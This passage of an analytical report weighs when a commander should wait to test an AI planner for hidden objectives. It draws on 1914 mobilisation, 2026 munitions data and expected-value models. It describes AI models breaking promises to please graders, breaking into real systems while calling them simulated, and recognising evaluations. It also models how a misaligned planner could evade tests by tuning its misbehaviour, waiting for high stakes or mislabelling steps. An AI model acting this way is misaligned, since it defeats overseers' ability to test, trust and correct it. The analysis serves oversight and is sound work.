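Troop movements can be hard to reverse, even though trains run in both directions. In the summer of 1914, Germany's generals had only one plan for a large war. It sent seven of the first eight armies against France, mainly through Belgium, before turning on Russia. The plan depended on a strict railway timetable, in which a single army corps needed 280 trains, according to HistoryNet.

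Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered mobilisation on 1 August. His two-sentence order, which appears in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization*, told the army and navy to prepare for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans" and made 2 August the first day of mobilisation. It did not mention France or Belgium, because the attack on them was in the plans. Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* notes that some people outside the General Staff thought Germany could mobilise without going straight to war, although its first troops were due to cross a frontier within hours.

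Then the German ambassador in London, who had misunderstood the British foreign secretary, telegraphed that Britain would guarantee France's neutrality. The delighted Kaiser called back Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, and told him to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke refused, saying that the arrangements had taken a year to prepare and that, once settled, they "cannot be altered".

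There was still time to stop the trains, because the first day of mobilisation was still to come. Stopping the first troops was harder. The Kaiser ordered that nobody should cross the frontier, but WW2 Weapons' *Diary August 1, 1914* records that a German company entered Luxembourg that day to seize a railway and telegraph junction. Weapons and Warfare's *Initial Border and Railway Security Operations in the West* explains that the General Staff was in a hurry because it expected the French to blow up railway bridges and tunnels, possibly before any declaration of war.

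Redirecting the whole army was a much larger task, and it is still unclear whether Germany could have done it. HistoryNet says the railway staff practised rerouting trains every year. Hermann von Staabs, who had run the General Staff's railway department, wrote a book in 1925 to show that Moltke was wrong. According to HistoryNet, he claimed he could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. But Staabs was defending his old department, and nobody tested the claim. HistoryNet also says a detailed plan for an eastern attack was available, but Moltke had abandoned the eastern deployment plan in 1913.

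That earlier decision did much to rule out a war against Russia alone. It would have seemed harmless because it moved no troops and alarmed no neighbour, but it left the Kaiser without an alternative when he wanted one. An AI's plan may contain similar steps, such as reassigning the officers who know the fallback plan or using ships that the fallback requires. The staff should count these steps as irreversible unless it can restore the fallback in time.

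Mobilisation also provoked other countries. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) describes how the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, took a "calculated risk" by supporting Austria in what he hoped would be a local war with Serbia. The gamble failed partly because Russia ordered general mobilisation, which led Germany to do the same. Late on 1 August, the Kaiser learned that Britain had made no offer and told Moltke to proceed as planned. German troops entered Belgium three days later, and Britain declared war.

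### Missiles spent in the 2026 Iran war

Interceptors are missiles that destroy incoming missiles or aircraft. They can take years to replace, so firing them may be hard to undo, even though it is defensive and may look like the most cautious part of a plan.

CSIS's *Last Rounds?* examined seven important American munitions after the first 39 days of the war with Iran, which ended in a ceasefire in April 2026. US forces may have used more than half of the prewar stock of four of them. The table's interceptor figures come from Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026), which took them from CSIS, and its Tomahawk stock comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). The recovery dates and the number of Tomahawks used come from *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by CSIS researcher Chris Park.

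| Munition | Stock before the war | Used by the April ceasefire | Expected return to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | About 3,000 | More than 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| Patriot interceptor | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD interceptor | 360 | 190–290 | End of 2029 |
| SM-3 naval interceptor | 410 | 130–250 | Early 2029 |
| SM-6 naval interceptor | 1,160 | 190–370 | Early 2029 |

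Real stocks are secret, so analysts estimate them from budget documents and reports of the fighting, and the estimates differ. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the prewar stock of THAAD interceptors at 452, not 360.

Stocks of some munitions fell further when fighting resumed in the summer. By late July, about 65% of the Patriots were gone and as few as 759 remained (ABC News, *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026). CSIS's November count put the losses at two-thirds of the Patriots, half of the THAAD interceptors and a third of the Tomahawks (summarised in J News Network, *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem*, 2026).

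The share of a stock that a force uses is a poor guide to how long the stock will take to recover. US forces fired about a third each of their Tomahawks and their JASSMs, an air-launched cruise missile. Park expects the JASSMs to return to their prewar level within about a year, because the Air Force has ordered nearly 500 a year for a decade and many are about to arrive. The Tomahawks will take more than four years because earlier orders were small. The Navy has asked for 785 more, but the first will not arrive until March 2030, and Park concludes that the problem now is time rather than money.

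Rebuilding munitions stocks also matters more for some future wars than for others. CSIS judged in April that the United States had enough munitions to continue fighting Iran, partly because cheaper bombs can replace long-range missiles once an enemy's air defences are gone. A guided bomb that costs less than $100,000 carries the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million JASSM. But the aircraft dropping it must fly much closer to the target, which would be far more dangerous against China. CSIS found no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and Standard Missile interceptors against ballistic missiles.

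By the summer, the shortage was affecting other decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and that President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a lack of interceptors. The Pentagon's spokesman told ABC News that the military had everything it needed. If the reports are right, firing interceptors in the spring left the United States with fewer options in the summer.

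None of this shows that US forces should have held their fire. According to CSIS, the policy reflects a preference for winning the current war over saving weapons for one that may never happen. A commander assessing an AI's plan needs to know which munitions it would use, when replacements would arrive and what those munitions would otherwise defend, because forces following the plan could capture the port on schedule but leave the capital without interceptors for three years.

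### Access for the AI itself

A plan written by an AI may also include steps that give the AI access or authority, such as a connection to the supply network or permission to reassign aircraft without asking. These steps look easy to undo because an administrator can revoke a password in minutes.

Restoring the earlier state can take much longer than withdrawing the AI's access. While it had access, the AI could have copied secret data, created other accounts or changed software, and withdrawing the first password would undo none of this. Meanwhile, the clerks who used to run the supply system move to other jobs, and the old system goes out of use. Switching back might be inconvenient after a month, but after two years it might mean training a new staff in the middle of a war. In this way, the army in the port example could become unable to fight without the AI.

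The staff should also check who would carry out the reversal. If the army can return to its old supply system only by using software that the AI controls, the staff should count the step as irreversible. An AI with a hidden objective might also react to losing one kind of access by using whatever access it still had.

### The steps compared

Apart from the figure for interceptors, the times in this table are rough and would vary with the forces and the enemy.

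| Step | Recall time | Restoration time | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile strike | None after launch | Never for lives, months or years for buildings | Deaths, a spent missile and the enemy's response |
| Bomber strike | Until the crew releases its weapons | As for a missile strike | After a recall, an enemy who may know that the aircraft were coming |
| Jamming a satellite | Seconds | Seconds | The enemy's knowledge of the method |
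| Destroying a satellite | Usually none after launch | Years | Debris in orbit |
| Cyberattack using a secret exploit | Until the code runs | Days to months for the victim, possibly never for the exploit | A flaw that the enemy can now repair |
| Public ultimatum | Until publication | Months or years | Lost credibility, or a war that neither side wanted |
| Naval blockade | Hours | Days or weeks | Resentment, and the results of any clash at sea |
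| Moving troops away from a frontier | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Whatever the enemy did in the meantime |
| Firing interceptors | None after launch | Roughly three to four years at 2026 delivery rates | Places without defences |
| Giving an AI access to supply systems | Minutes | Weeks to years | Copied data and lost skills |

Until the examiners report, the commander should be most reluctant to order the steps with the longest restoration times, though a long restoration time is not a reason to reject a step. A planner may be able to put the reversible steps first.

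### Why an opaque plan is harder to sort

A staff can classify every step correctly and still misjudge the whole plan. Suppose the AI's plan moves five brigades from the frontier to a port, and each could return by rail in two days. An officer who checks the orders one by one will mark all five as reversible within two days. But if the port has only one railway line, which can carry one brigade at a time, the full force needs ten days to return. An enemy that can cross the frontier in four days could then attack before most of the brigades are back, and the officer's list would not show this risk.

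Casualties can have the same effect. Walt quotes George Ball, a senior American diplomat who warned against escalation in Vietnam because heavy casualties would start "a well-nigh irreversible process". Each new deployment was a limited step, but the losses made it harder to stop. Walt adds that past losses are no reason to accept further ones. Such reasoning is common, though, so a staff should expect its own government to follow it.

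Officers who understand a plan know which steps depend on one another, so they can look for combinations that would be hard to undo. With an opaque plan, they may not see why the AI chose particular brigades or which other steps use the same railway. Even without the AI's reasons, they can check the position the plan would create. For each day of the operation, the staff can write down where every unit would be, what it would have left and which systems the AI would control, then work out how long the force would need to return to the fallback plan. This works less well for software and networks, where officers may be unable to tell what a step does. Those steps should count as irreversible until an engineer shows otherwise.

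The AI could sort the steps in seconds, but its labels are no more trustworthy than its plan. If it had a hidden objective, it would have a reason to call a permanent step reversible to win early approval and, once the operation had begun, to say that stopping was impossible.

The Kaiser faced a human version of this problem, because he had to rely on Moltke to tell him whether the timetable could change. *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, from German History in Documents and Images, records that on 29 July Moltke urged the chancellor to mobilise against Russia and accepted that this would probably bring in France. Mombauer argues in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* that Germany's military leaders wanted to fight before they lost the chance of winning. Moltke may have sincerely believed that the plan could not be changed, and he would have had good reason to fear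 chaos on the railways. But he also wanted the war that the plan would bring, so the Kaiser needed a second opinion from someone who understood the railways.

A commander can ask the people who would have to reverse a step whether it can be undone. Railway officers can say how long the brigades would take to return, and supply officers can try to run one depot without the AI for a day. A trial like this is better evidence than anyone's label of the step as reversible or irreversible.

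### The port plan if half the loss is repairable

Suppose this work shows that the army could repair half of the loss of 900, after subtracting the cost of the repairs and the harm done before they were complete. It might do so by returning its supplies and communications to systems of its own. The loss from a hidden objective is then 450. With a credence of 5% and the other inputs unchanged, the values are:

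Execute now = 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 450 = 95 − 22.5 = 72.5

Wait, then execute only if the test clears the planner = 0.855 × 80 − 0.020 × 450 = 68.4 − 9 = 59.4

The commander should now execute at once, which is better than waiting by 13.1, whereas waiting was better by 0.4 when the whole loss was permanent. The test is less useful now because each bad plan it stops would have done half as much harm. Its quasi-option value falls from 19.4 to 5.9, while the commander still gives up 19 by waiting.

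At a credence of 5%, executing the plan immediately is better than waiting if the loss is below about 887. Reducing the loss from 900 to 450 also raises the range of credences at which the commander should wait, from between 4.9% and 16.7% to between 9.4% and 28.6%. If the damage can be repaired, the commander should therefore be more willing to act at low credences, and more willing at high ones to test the planner instead of rejecting its plan.

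The army can repair the damage only if someone notices it in time. This is a serious problem with a hidden objective, because the port could fall on schedule and every report could look good. Suppose the credence that the plan has a hidden objective is 8%, and the army could repair half the loss but has only a 40% chance of noticing it in time. The expected loss if there is a hidden objective is then 900 − 0.4 × 450 = 720. Executing now is worth 34.4 and waiting for the test is worth 43.2, so the commander should wait. If the army were certain to notice, executing now would be worth 56 and waiting would be worth 51.8, so the commander should act.

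A false label can cause the same mistake. If the AI persuades the commander with a credence of 8% that half the loss is repairable when none of it is, the commander will execute at once and expect to gain 56. The true expected gain is 20, which is 17.4 less than from waiting for the test.

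## Estimating the chance of hidden objectives and what a delay would reveal

The calculations for the port assume a 5% chance that the planner has hidden objectives and a test that catches 60% of planners that do. A real commander would need grounds for both numbers. Research from 2025 and 2026 provides some evidence, though more about how tests fail than about how many AI planners have hidden objectives.

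### The credence before any test

No record shows how many past AI planners had hidden objectives, so the commander cannot look up a base rate. It helps to estimate separately the chance that the AI has a hidden objective and the chance that, if it has one, this plan serves it. If the commander puts the first at 20% and the second at 25%, the chance that the plan serves a hidden objective is 5%. AI specialists are better placed to judge the first number, and the staff can judge the second by considering how much the plan would help an AI that had a hidden objective. Moving a field hospital would help it little, whatever the objective, but putting the army's supplies on systems the AI runs would help it a great deal.

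The credence also has to cover only hidden objectives that would cause a loss of 900. Few unintended aims would leave the army dependent on the AI, so most would cause a smaller loss. A staff that counts every bad habit of the AI as a hidden objective, and still enters 900 for the loss, will exaggerate the danger.

Waiting becomes the best choice when the chance of hidden objectives reaches about 4.9%, but few people could justify an estimate of 5% over one of 4%. A mistake that close to the threshold does little harm. A commander who waits when the true chance is 4% gives up only about 5 compared with executing at once.

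### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that training can produce an aim nobody intended. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

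The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, separated them by changing what the model believed. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at different stages of training, and trained them further on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy of each checkpoint was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another on documents in which these were reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool in a programming task that they could finish only by using it.

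At an early checkpoint, the model broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap was also much larger at the late checkpoint in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

These results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints had received no safety training. Released models go through more training, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often a deployed planner would fail to do what it said it would.

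It is also unclear how much harm such an aim would do at the port. A planner that had learned to please its grader would aim for a high rating from the staff and might play down the plan's weaknesses, but it would not particularly aim to control the army's supplies. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may please its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later, and their method cannot tell these motives apart. The study is a good reason not to set the credence at zero, but it gives no percentage for objectives that would cause a loss of 900.

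### Break-ins during cybersecurity exercises

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. All four happened in exercises that asked the model to attack a fictional target and retrieve secret text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter a security company's database.

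Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's researchers came to doubt that this was an honest reading of the evidence. They showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the incident from earlier points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then mentioned that possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet.

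This is not evidence of a hidden objective, though it looks alarming for anyone who relies on an AI planner. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other AI agents or tried to evade oversight. The models were reckless in pursuing their assigned goal. A reckless planner could do great harm at the port, for example by cutting the power to a hospital because no order forbade it. In the worked example, the average gain of 100 already includes that danger as one of the AI's possible mistakes.

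The assessment also does not show that hidden objectives are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, but it was looking for signs of internet access, and a planner could have a hidden objective without leaving any.

According to the assessment, Anthropic audited these models before release and found no warning of misconduct this severe. Yet when the researchers later built a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The auditors had missed this behaviour because they had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. This gives a commander reason to doubt that any test catches 60% of bad planners, especially if the test looks little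 like a military campaign.

### How a test result changes the credence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A credence of 5% is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

Odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result with a hidden objective ÷ chance of the result without one)

At the port, a bad planner is flagged 60% of the time and a sound one 10%, so a flag multiplies the odds that the planner is bad by six. A clear result, which a bad planner gets 40% of the time and a sound one 90%, divides those odds by only 2.25. The commander will order the attack based on a clear result, which is weaker evidence than a flag.

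A clear result on a second test with the same rates lowers the credence from 2.3% to about 1.0% if the two tests' errors are independent. But if the bad planners that pass one test always pass the other, the credence stays at 2.3% however many times the examiners repeat the testing. The errors are likely to be related when a planner passes because it has recognised that it is being tested.

### Kovařík and colleagues' thousand tests

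*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests. If the AI writes secure code every time, the company uses it for 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, would aim to insert security flaws into the real work. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI is misaligned.

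Suppose a misaligned AI inserts a flaw 1% of the time in every setting. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. After a perfect score, the company's credence that the AI is misaligned falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. The port commander's would fall from 5% to about 1 in 440,000.

A more capable AI would choose its rate of misbehaviour with the tests in mind. If it cannot tell a test from real work, it has to use the same rate, p, in both. A higher rate plants more flaws in real work but makes it less likely that the company will ever use the AI. In the simplest version, where the AI gains nothing from real tasks on which it behaves well, it chooses p to make this amount as large as possible:

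(1 − p)^1,000 × p × 10,000

The expected number of flaws planted after testing is the chance that the AI passes all the tests multiplied by the number of flaws it would then be expected to plant. This product is highest when the AI plants flaws at a rate of p = 1/1,001 per task. At that rate, the AI has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in 10,000 tasks. A pass would lower the port commander's credence that the AI has a hidden objective from 5% to 1.9%.

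With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the AI would misbehave more rarely to compensate, so it would still pass about 37% of the time. But it would then plant only about one flaw instead of ten. The extra tests therefore make the misaligned AIs that pass less harmful, without catching more of them.

The result also depends on what the AI wants. If behaving well on a real task is worth even a thousandth as much to it as planting a flaw in one, the formula puts its best rate of planting flaws at zero. Such an AI would pass every test and do no harm, because it would never risk losing its place.

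If a bad AI can always tell tests from real work, it will behave perfectly in all 1,000 tests and plant flaws as soon as the company starts to use it. A good AI is equally likely to get a perfect score, so the score does not change the credence that the AI is bad, even if the company runs a million tests.

Between these extremes, an AI may only sometimes see a clue to whether it is being tested or doing real work. If real work often contains a clue that no test could, the AI can behave well until it sees one, so it passes every test and more tests do not help. If tests often contain clues that they are tests, an AI that sees no such clue can infer that it is probably doing real work and misbehave. Examiners then have some chance of catching it in a test that looked real. A wartime planner is closer to the first, more dangerous case, because live reports from thousands of ships, aircraft and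 sensors are hard to imitate in an exercise.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an AI that can do harm its examiners would not recognise. They call this action "pretend", and in their model a misaligned AI always prefers it to behaving well. Officers testing a plan they cannot follow face this problem, because they cannot tell a treacherous order from a clever one. They therefore learn little about the AI's motives by watching it draw up more such plans. They would learn more from tasks whose right answers they already know, although the AI might recognise those as tests.

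The paper presents these models as simple illustrations. It warns against concluding that enough tests can make the harm as small as one likes, because this isn't true when the AI can hide harm or can sometimes be sure it is not being tested.

### The thousand tests applied to the port

The three main cases can replace the 60% test in the worked example. Suppose the tests never flag a sound planner. Waiting is then worth:

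0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 900 × (share of bad planners that pass) = 76 − 45 × (share that pass)

Executing at once is worth 50, as before.

| Planner with a hidden objective | Chance of passing | Credence after a pass | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 76 |
| Plans ahead, cannot recognise tests | 37% | 1.9% | 59 |
| Plans ahead, always recognises tests | 100% | 5% | 31 |

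Waiting is clearly right if the planner cannot recognise the tests, and clearly wrong if it always can. Even with no false alarms, the test has to catch at least 42% of bad planners to justify the delay. With the original false-alarm rate of 10%, it has to catch about 59%, which is why the 60% test was barely worth waiting for. Each percentage point of false alarms takes 0.76 off the value of waiting, while each point of catch rate adds only 0.45. Reducing false alarms by one point therefore makes waiting more valuable even if the catch rate falls by one and a half points.

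The calculation counts the full loss of 900 whenever a bad planner passes, even if the planner misbehaves in only about one in 1,000 tasks, because a campaign plan can contain thousands of separate orders. At that rate, a plan with 10,000 orders would include about ten bad ones, and a single bad order in a critical annex might be enough to cause the full loss.

A commander will not know which kind of planner wrote the plan. If every planner with a hidden objective plans ahead and there are no false alarms, waiting is worthwhile only when fewer than about a third of these planners recognise tests. Those that pass a test are disproportionately the ones that recognised it, so the cases that remain after a clean record are the ones further testing is least able to resolve.

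### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test, and by late 2026 it was common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that in one test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Changing supplier would not avoid the problem, because Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese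 AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

A model that suspects a test in 96% of tests may also suspect one in much of its real work, in which case its suspicion does not help it distinguish the two. Mythos 5, for example, called the real internet a simulation and attacked real companies. It would therefore be a mistake to use 96% as the share of planners that pass by recognising the test. To know whether a planner can distinguish tests from real work, examiners also need to know how often it suspects a test during real work.

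They also need to know whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, improving its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsening them if it was wrong.

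A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong forum post by the researcher peralice (2026), describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. The line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

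*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, investigators who examined the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But the report gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

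If models do worse in tests than in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen found, the test will flag too many sound planners. If planners behave better when they notice a test, it will miss bad ones. Suppose the catch rate at the port fell from 60% to about 12%, the same proportional drop as in Fable 5.2's cheating. With a 10% false alarm rate, a flag would then raise the estimated chance of a hidden objective only from 5% to about 6%. The commander would order the attack whatever the result, so the delay would have no benefit.

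### Evidence available in hours, days and months

Developers combine tests with other checks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits by investigators who try to provoke misbehaviour. Which of these a commander can use depends on how long the operation can wait and who has access to the model. The times in the table are rough estimates for trained examiners who are ready to start.

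| Evidence | Time needed | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-checks by other AIs | Minutes to hours | Several models on a secure network | The AIs may share faults |
| Behavioural tests | Hours to days | Permission to run the planner | The planner may recognise them |
| Written reasoning and follow-up questions | Hours to days | The planner's working notes | Its stated reasons may not be its real ones |
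| Examination of internals | Days to weeks | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | The findings are hard to interpret |
| Audits with methods tried on planted objectives | Weeks to months | The weights, and the means to retrain copies | Planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones |

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which examiners can read quickly but which can also mislead them. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the record of the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's written claims that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Questioning the model has similar limits. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question,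 and in 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note.

Examining an AI's internal activity avoids relying on its own account. Anthropic examined Mythos 5 with one tool that describes this activity in ordinary sentences and another that matches it to single words. The results suggested that the model was sometimes less sure of its surroundings than it claimed, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak and warns that the first tool can produce made-up descriptions. Its researchers still trust the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, mainly because they have more experience interpreting them. Examining a military planner's internals would therefore not settle for a commander whether it has hidden objectives.

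For every row of the table, examiners cannot work out a catch rate from ordinary planners, because nobody knows which of them have hidden objectives. But examiners can train a model to have one and see whether their methods find it. Højmark and colleagues did something close to this when they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, their method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader instead. The researchers attribute this more to weak training of that version than to the method. They also warn that planted preferences like these are probably shallow, so a catch rate measured on them may be too high for an objective that developed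 over a long training run.

This kind of work is too slow for a commander who receives a plan on Monday and must decide by Thursday. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 altered copies of each o3 checkpoint for the coding-style part of their study alone. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, signed an eight-week agreement to investigate the Claude incidents. Even without an extension, which the agreement allows, that is longer than the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models.

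But most of the work of checking an AI for hidden objectives does not depend on the plan, so examiners can do it before any plan exists. A long audit in peacetime raises or lowers the initial estimate of the chance that it has them, without delaying the operation. Examiners then need the delay only for evidence that nobody could have gathered earlier, such as how the planner behaves when they change details of this operation, or what another AI finds in the plan's annexes.

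### Cross-checks by other AIs

Hill and Blair propose a check that would work at machine speed. They take it from field artillery, where a crew fires only when two independent calculations of the aim agree within a set tolerance. In what they call calibration by consensus, several AIs with different algorithms or training data work on the same problem, and the commander sees a recommendation only if their answers converge. In calibration by disagreement, conflicting answers prompt people to look for biases, bad data or odd behaviour, much as gunners correct their aim after seeing where the first shell lands.

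The comparison with artillery is weaker for a campaign. Two sound calculations for aiming a gun at a given point must agree because only one answer is correct, but there may be many good ways to take a port, and two sound planners could easily choose different ones. Requiring the AIs to agree would also tend to screen out the brilliant, baffling plans that Hill and Blair want commanders to be able to use, since these may be plans that only one AI can find. It makes more sense to give the finished plan to the other AIs and ask them to look for orders that serve no military purpose.

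A further objection to either use is that the AIs may share faults, because developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods. After Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during one of the British institute's own exercises, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how it reasoned in simulated versions of the exercise. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problems were worst in Mythos 5, but the paper also found similar results in models from other companies.

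In the port example, suppose two AIs check the planner, each catching 60% of bad planners and wrongly flagging 10% of sound ones, and the commander drops the plan if either objects. If their errors are unrelated, together they catch 84% of bad planners and wrongly flag 19% of sound ones. Waiting is then worth about 54, compared with 50.4 for one checker. If they instead miss the same bad planners but their false alarms remain unrelated, they catch only 60% and still wrongly flag 19%. Under the same rule, waiting is then worth about 44, which is less than executing at once. Before adding a second checker, examiners should test whether it catches planted objectives that the first one misses.

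### Why good conduct at low stakes may say little

Commanders usually learn to trust a subordinate by giving small tasks first and larger ones later. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) advise the Pentagon to do the same with AI, starting with realistic trials that have limited permissions and little at stake, then raising the stakes gradually. They accept that no test can show that a model is reliable, and compare testing to a background check, which can only turn up reasons for distrust.

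"The Rational Timing of Surprise" (1979), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, gives a reason to be careful about judging by a past record. It considers someone who has a resource for surprise, such as the ability to read an enemy's code, and who may lose it by using it. When the stakes vary from one occasion to the next, the best policy is to wait until they pass a certain threshold, even if that means accepting losses on smaller occasions. An opponent who judges by those smaller occasions will therefore be least prepared on the one that matters most.

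British intelligence used its double agents in this way in the Second World War. It controlled the German spies in Britain and for years had them send Germany a good deal of accurate information. In 1944, it used the trust they had earned to persuade German commanders that the Normandy landings were a diversion from a larger attack near Calais.

The same reasoning applies to a planner with a hidden objective that can exploit one task before its users find out and remove it. Suppose exploiting a routine task is worth 1 to it and exploiting a major campaign is worth 100. Each month there is a 2% chance of a campaign, and otherwise the task is routine. There is also a 1% chance each month that the users replace the planner for some other reason. With V for the value of holding out for a campaign:

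V = 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.99 × V

This gives a V of about 67. Exploiting a routine task would gain 1 and give up about 66, so the planner behaves perfectly on every routine task. A sound planner would also produce three years of faultless routine work, so by Bayes' rule that record should not change the users' credence. The planner would exploit a routine task only if its chance of being replaced each month were above about two in three. A patient planner has less to gain from waiting when armed forces replace their models frequently.

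This argument assumes a patient, calculating planner, and the models in Anthropic's incidents did not behave like one. They broke into outside systems during routine exercises, with little to gain, and did not try to hide it. Low-stakes trials can catch such reckless planners, and starting small also limits the damage while examiners learn. Pistillo and Stix's advice is sound for those purposes, but it does not justify treating an AI's long record on supply schedules as evidence about its plan to take a port.

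To learn how a patient planner would act when the stakes are high, examiners would have to make it believe the stakes are high. An elaborate exercise might do this, if the planner did not realize it was an exercise. Examiners could also adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by training a copy of the planner on documents that describe a real war in progress, then watching what it proposes. Højmark and colleagues suggest that changing a model's beliefs could reveal other traits that models hide when they suspect a test, but they doubt the method will keep working, because a more capable model may notice that someone has implanted the belief.

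## Estimating what is lost by waiting

The port example reduces everything lost by waiting to one figure, a fifth of the gain. A real delay can cause several kinds of loss at once. The gain may shrink, or the opportunity may disappear. The enemy may attack first or find out about the plan, and troops and ships may not be able to stay ready. Any harm that the plan was meant to stop continues in the meantime.

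The staff should estimate these losses separately, because they enter the calculation in different ways and different people know about them. Intelligence officers can judge how fast the enemy is digging in, and supply officers can judge how long loaded ships can wait. The AI could also provide estimates, but if it had a hidden objective, it would have a reason to exaggerate the urgency.

### How much delay the port plan can bear

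Let c be the share of the gain that the commander loses by waiting. With a credence of 5% and the test that catches 60% of bad planners:

Value of waiting = 85.5 × (1 − c) − 18

If delay did not reduce the gain, waiting would be worth 67.5. The value of waiting falls to 50, the same as executing at once, when the share of the gain lost to delay (c) is about 20.5%. The commander should therefore wait only if delay would reduce the gain by less than about a fifth.

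Now suppose that the gain stays at 100, but each day there is a 5% chance that the opportunity closes. The enemy might, for example, remove the fuel stocks that made the port worth taking. If the commander could not tell, the attack would go ahead with no gain and the same danger from a hidden objective. Waiting for a four-day test would be worth 51.6 and waiting for a five-day test 48.2, so only the four-day test would be worth the delay.

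A commander who could see that the fuel was gone would cancel the plan and avoid its danger. A five-day test would then be worth 52.2 and a six-day test 49.6. A reliable watch on the port therefore allows one more day of testing.

The longest delay a commander can justify also depends on the credence. The last column again assumes a 5% daily chance that the opportunity closes unseen.

| Credence | Largest share of the gain worth losing | Longest test worth running |
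|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | None |
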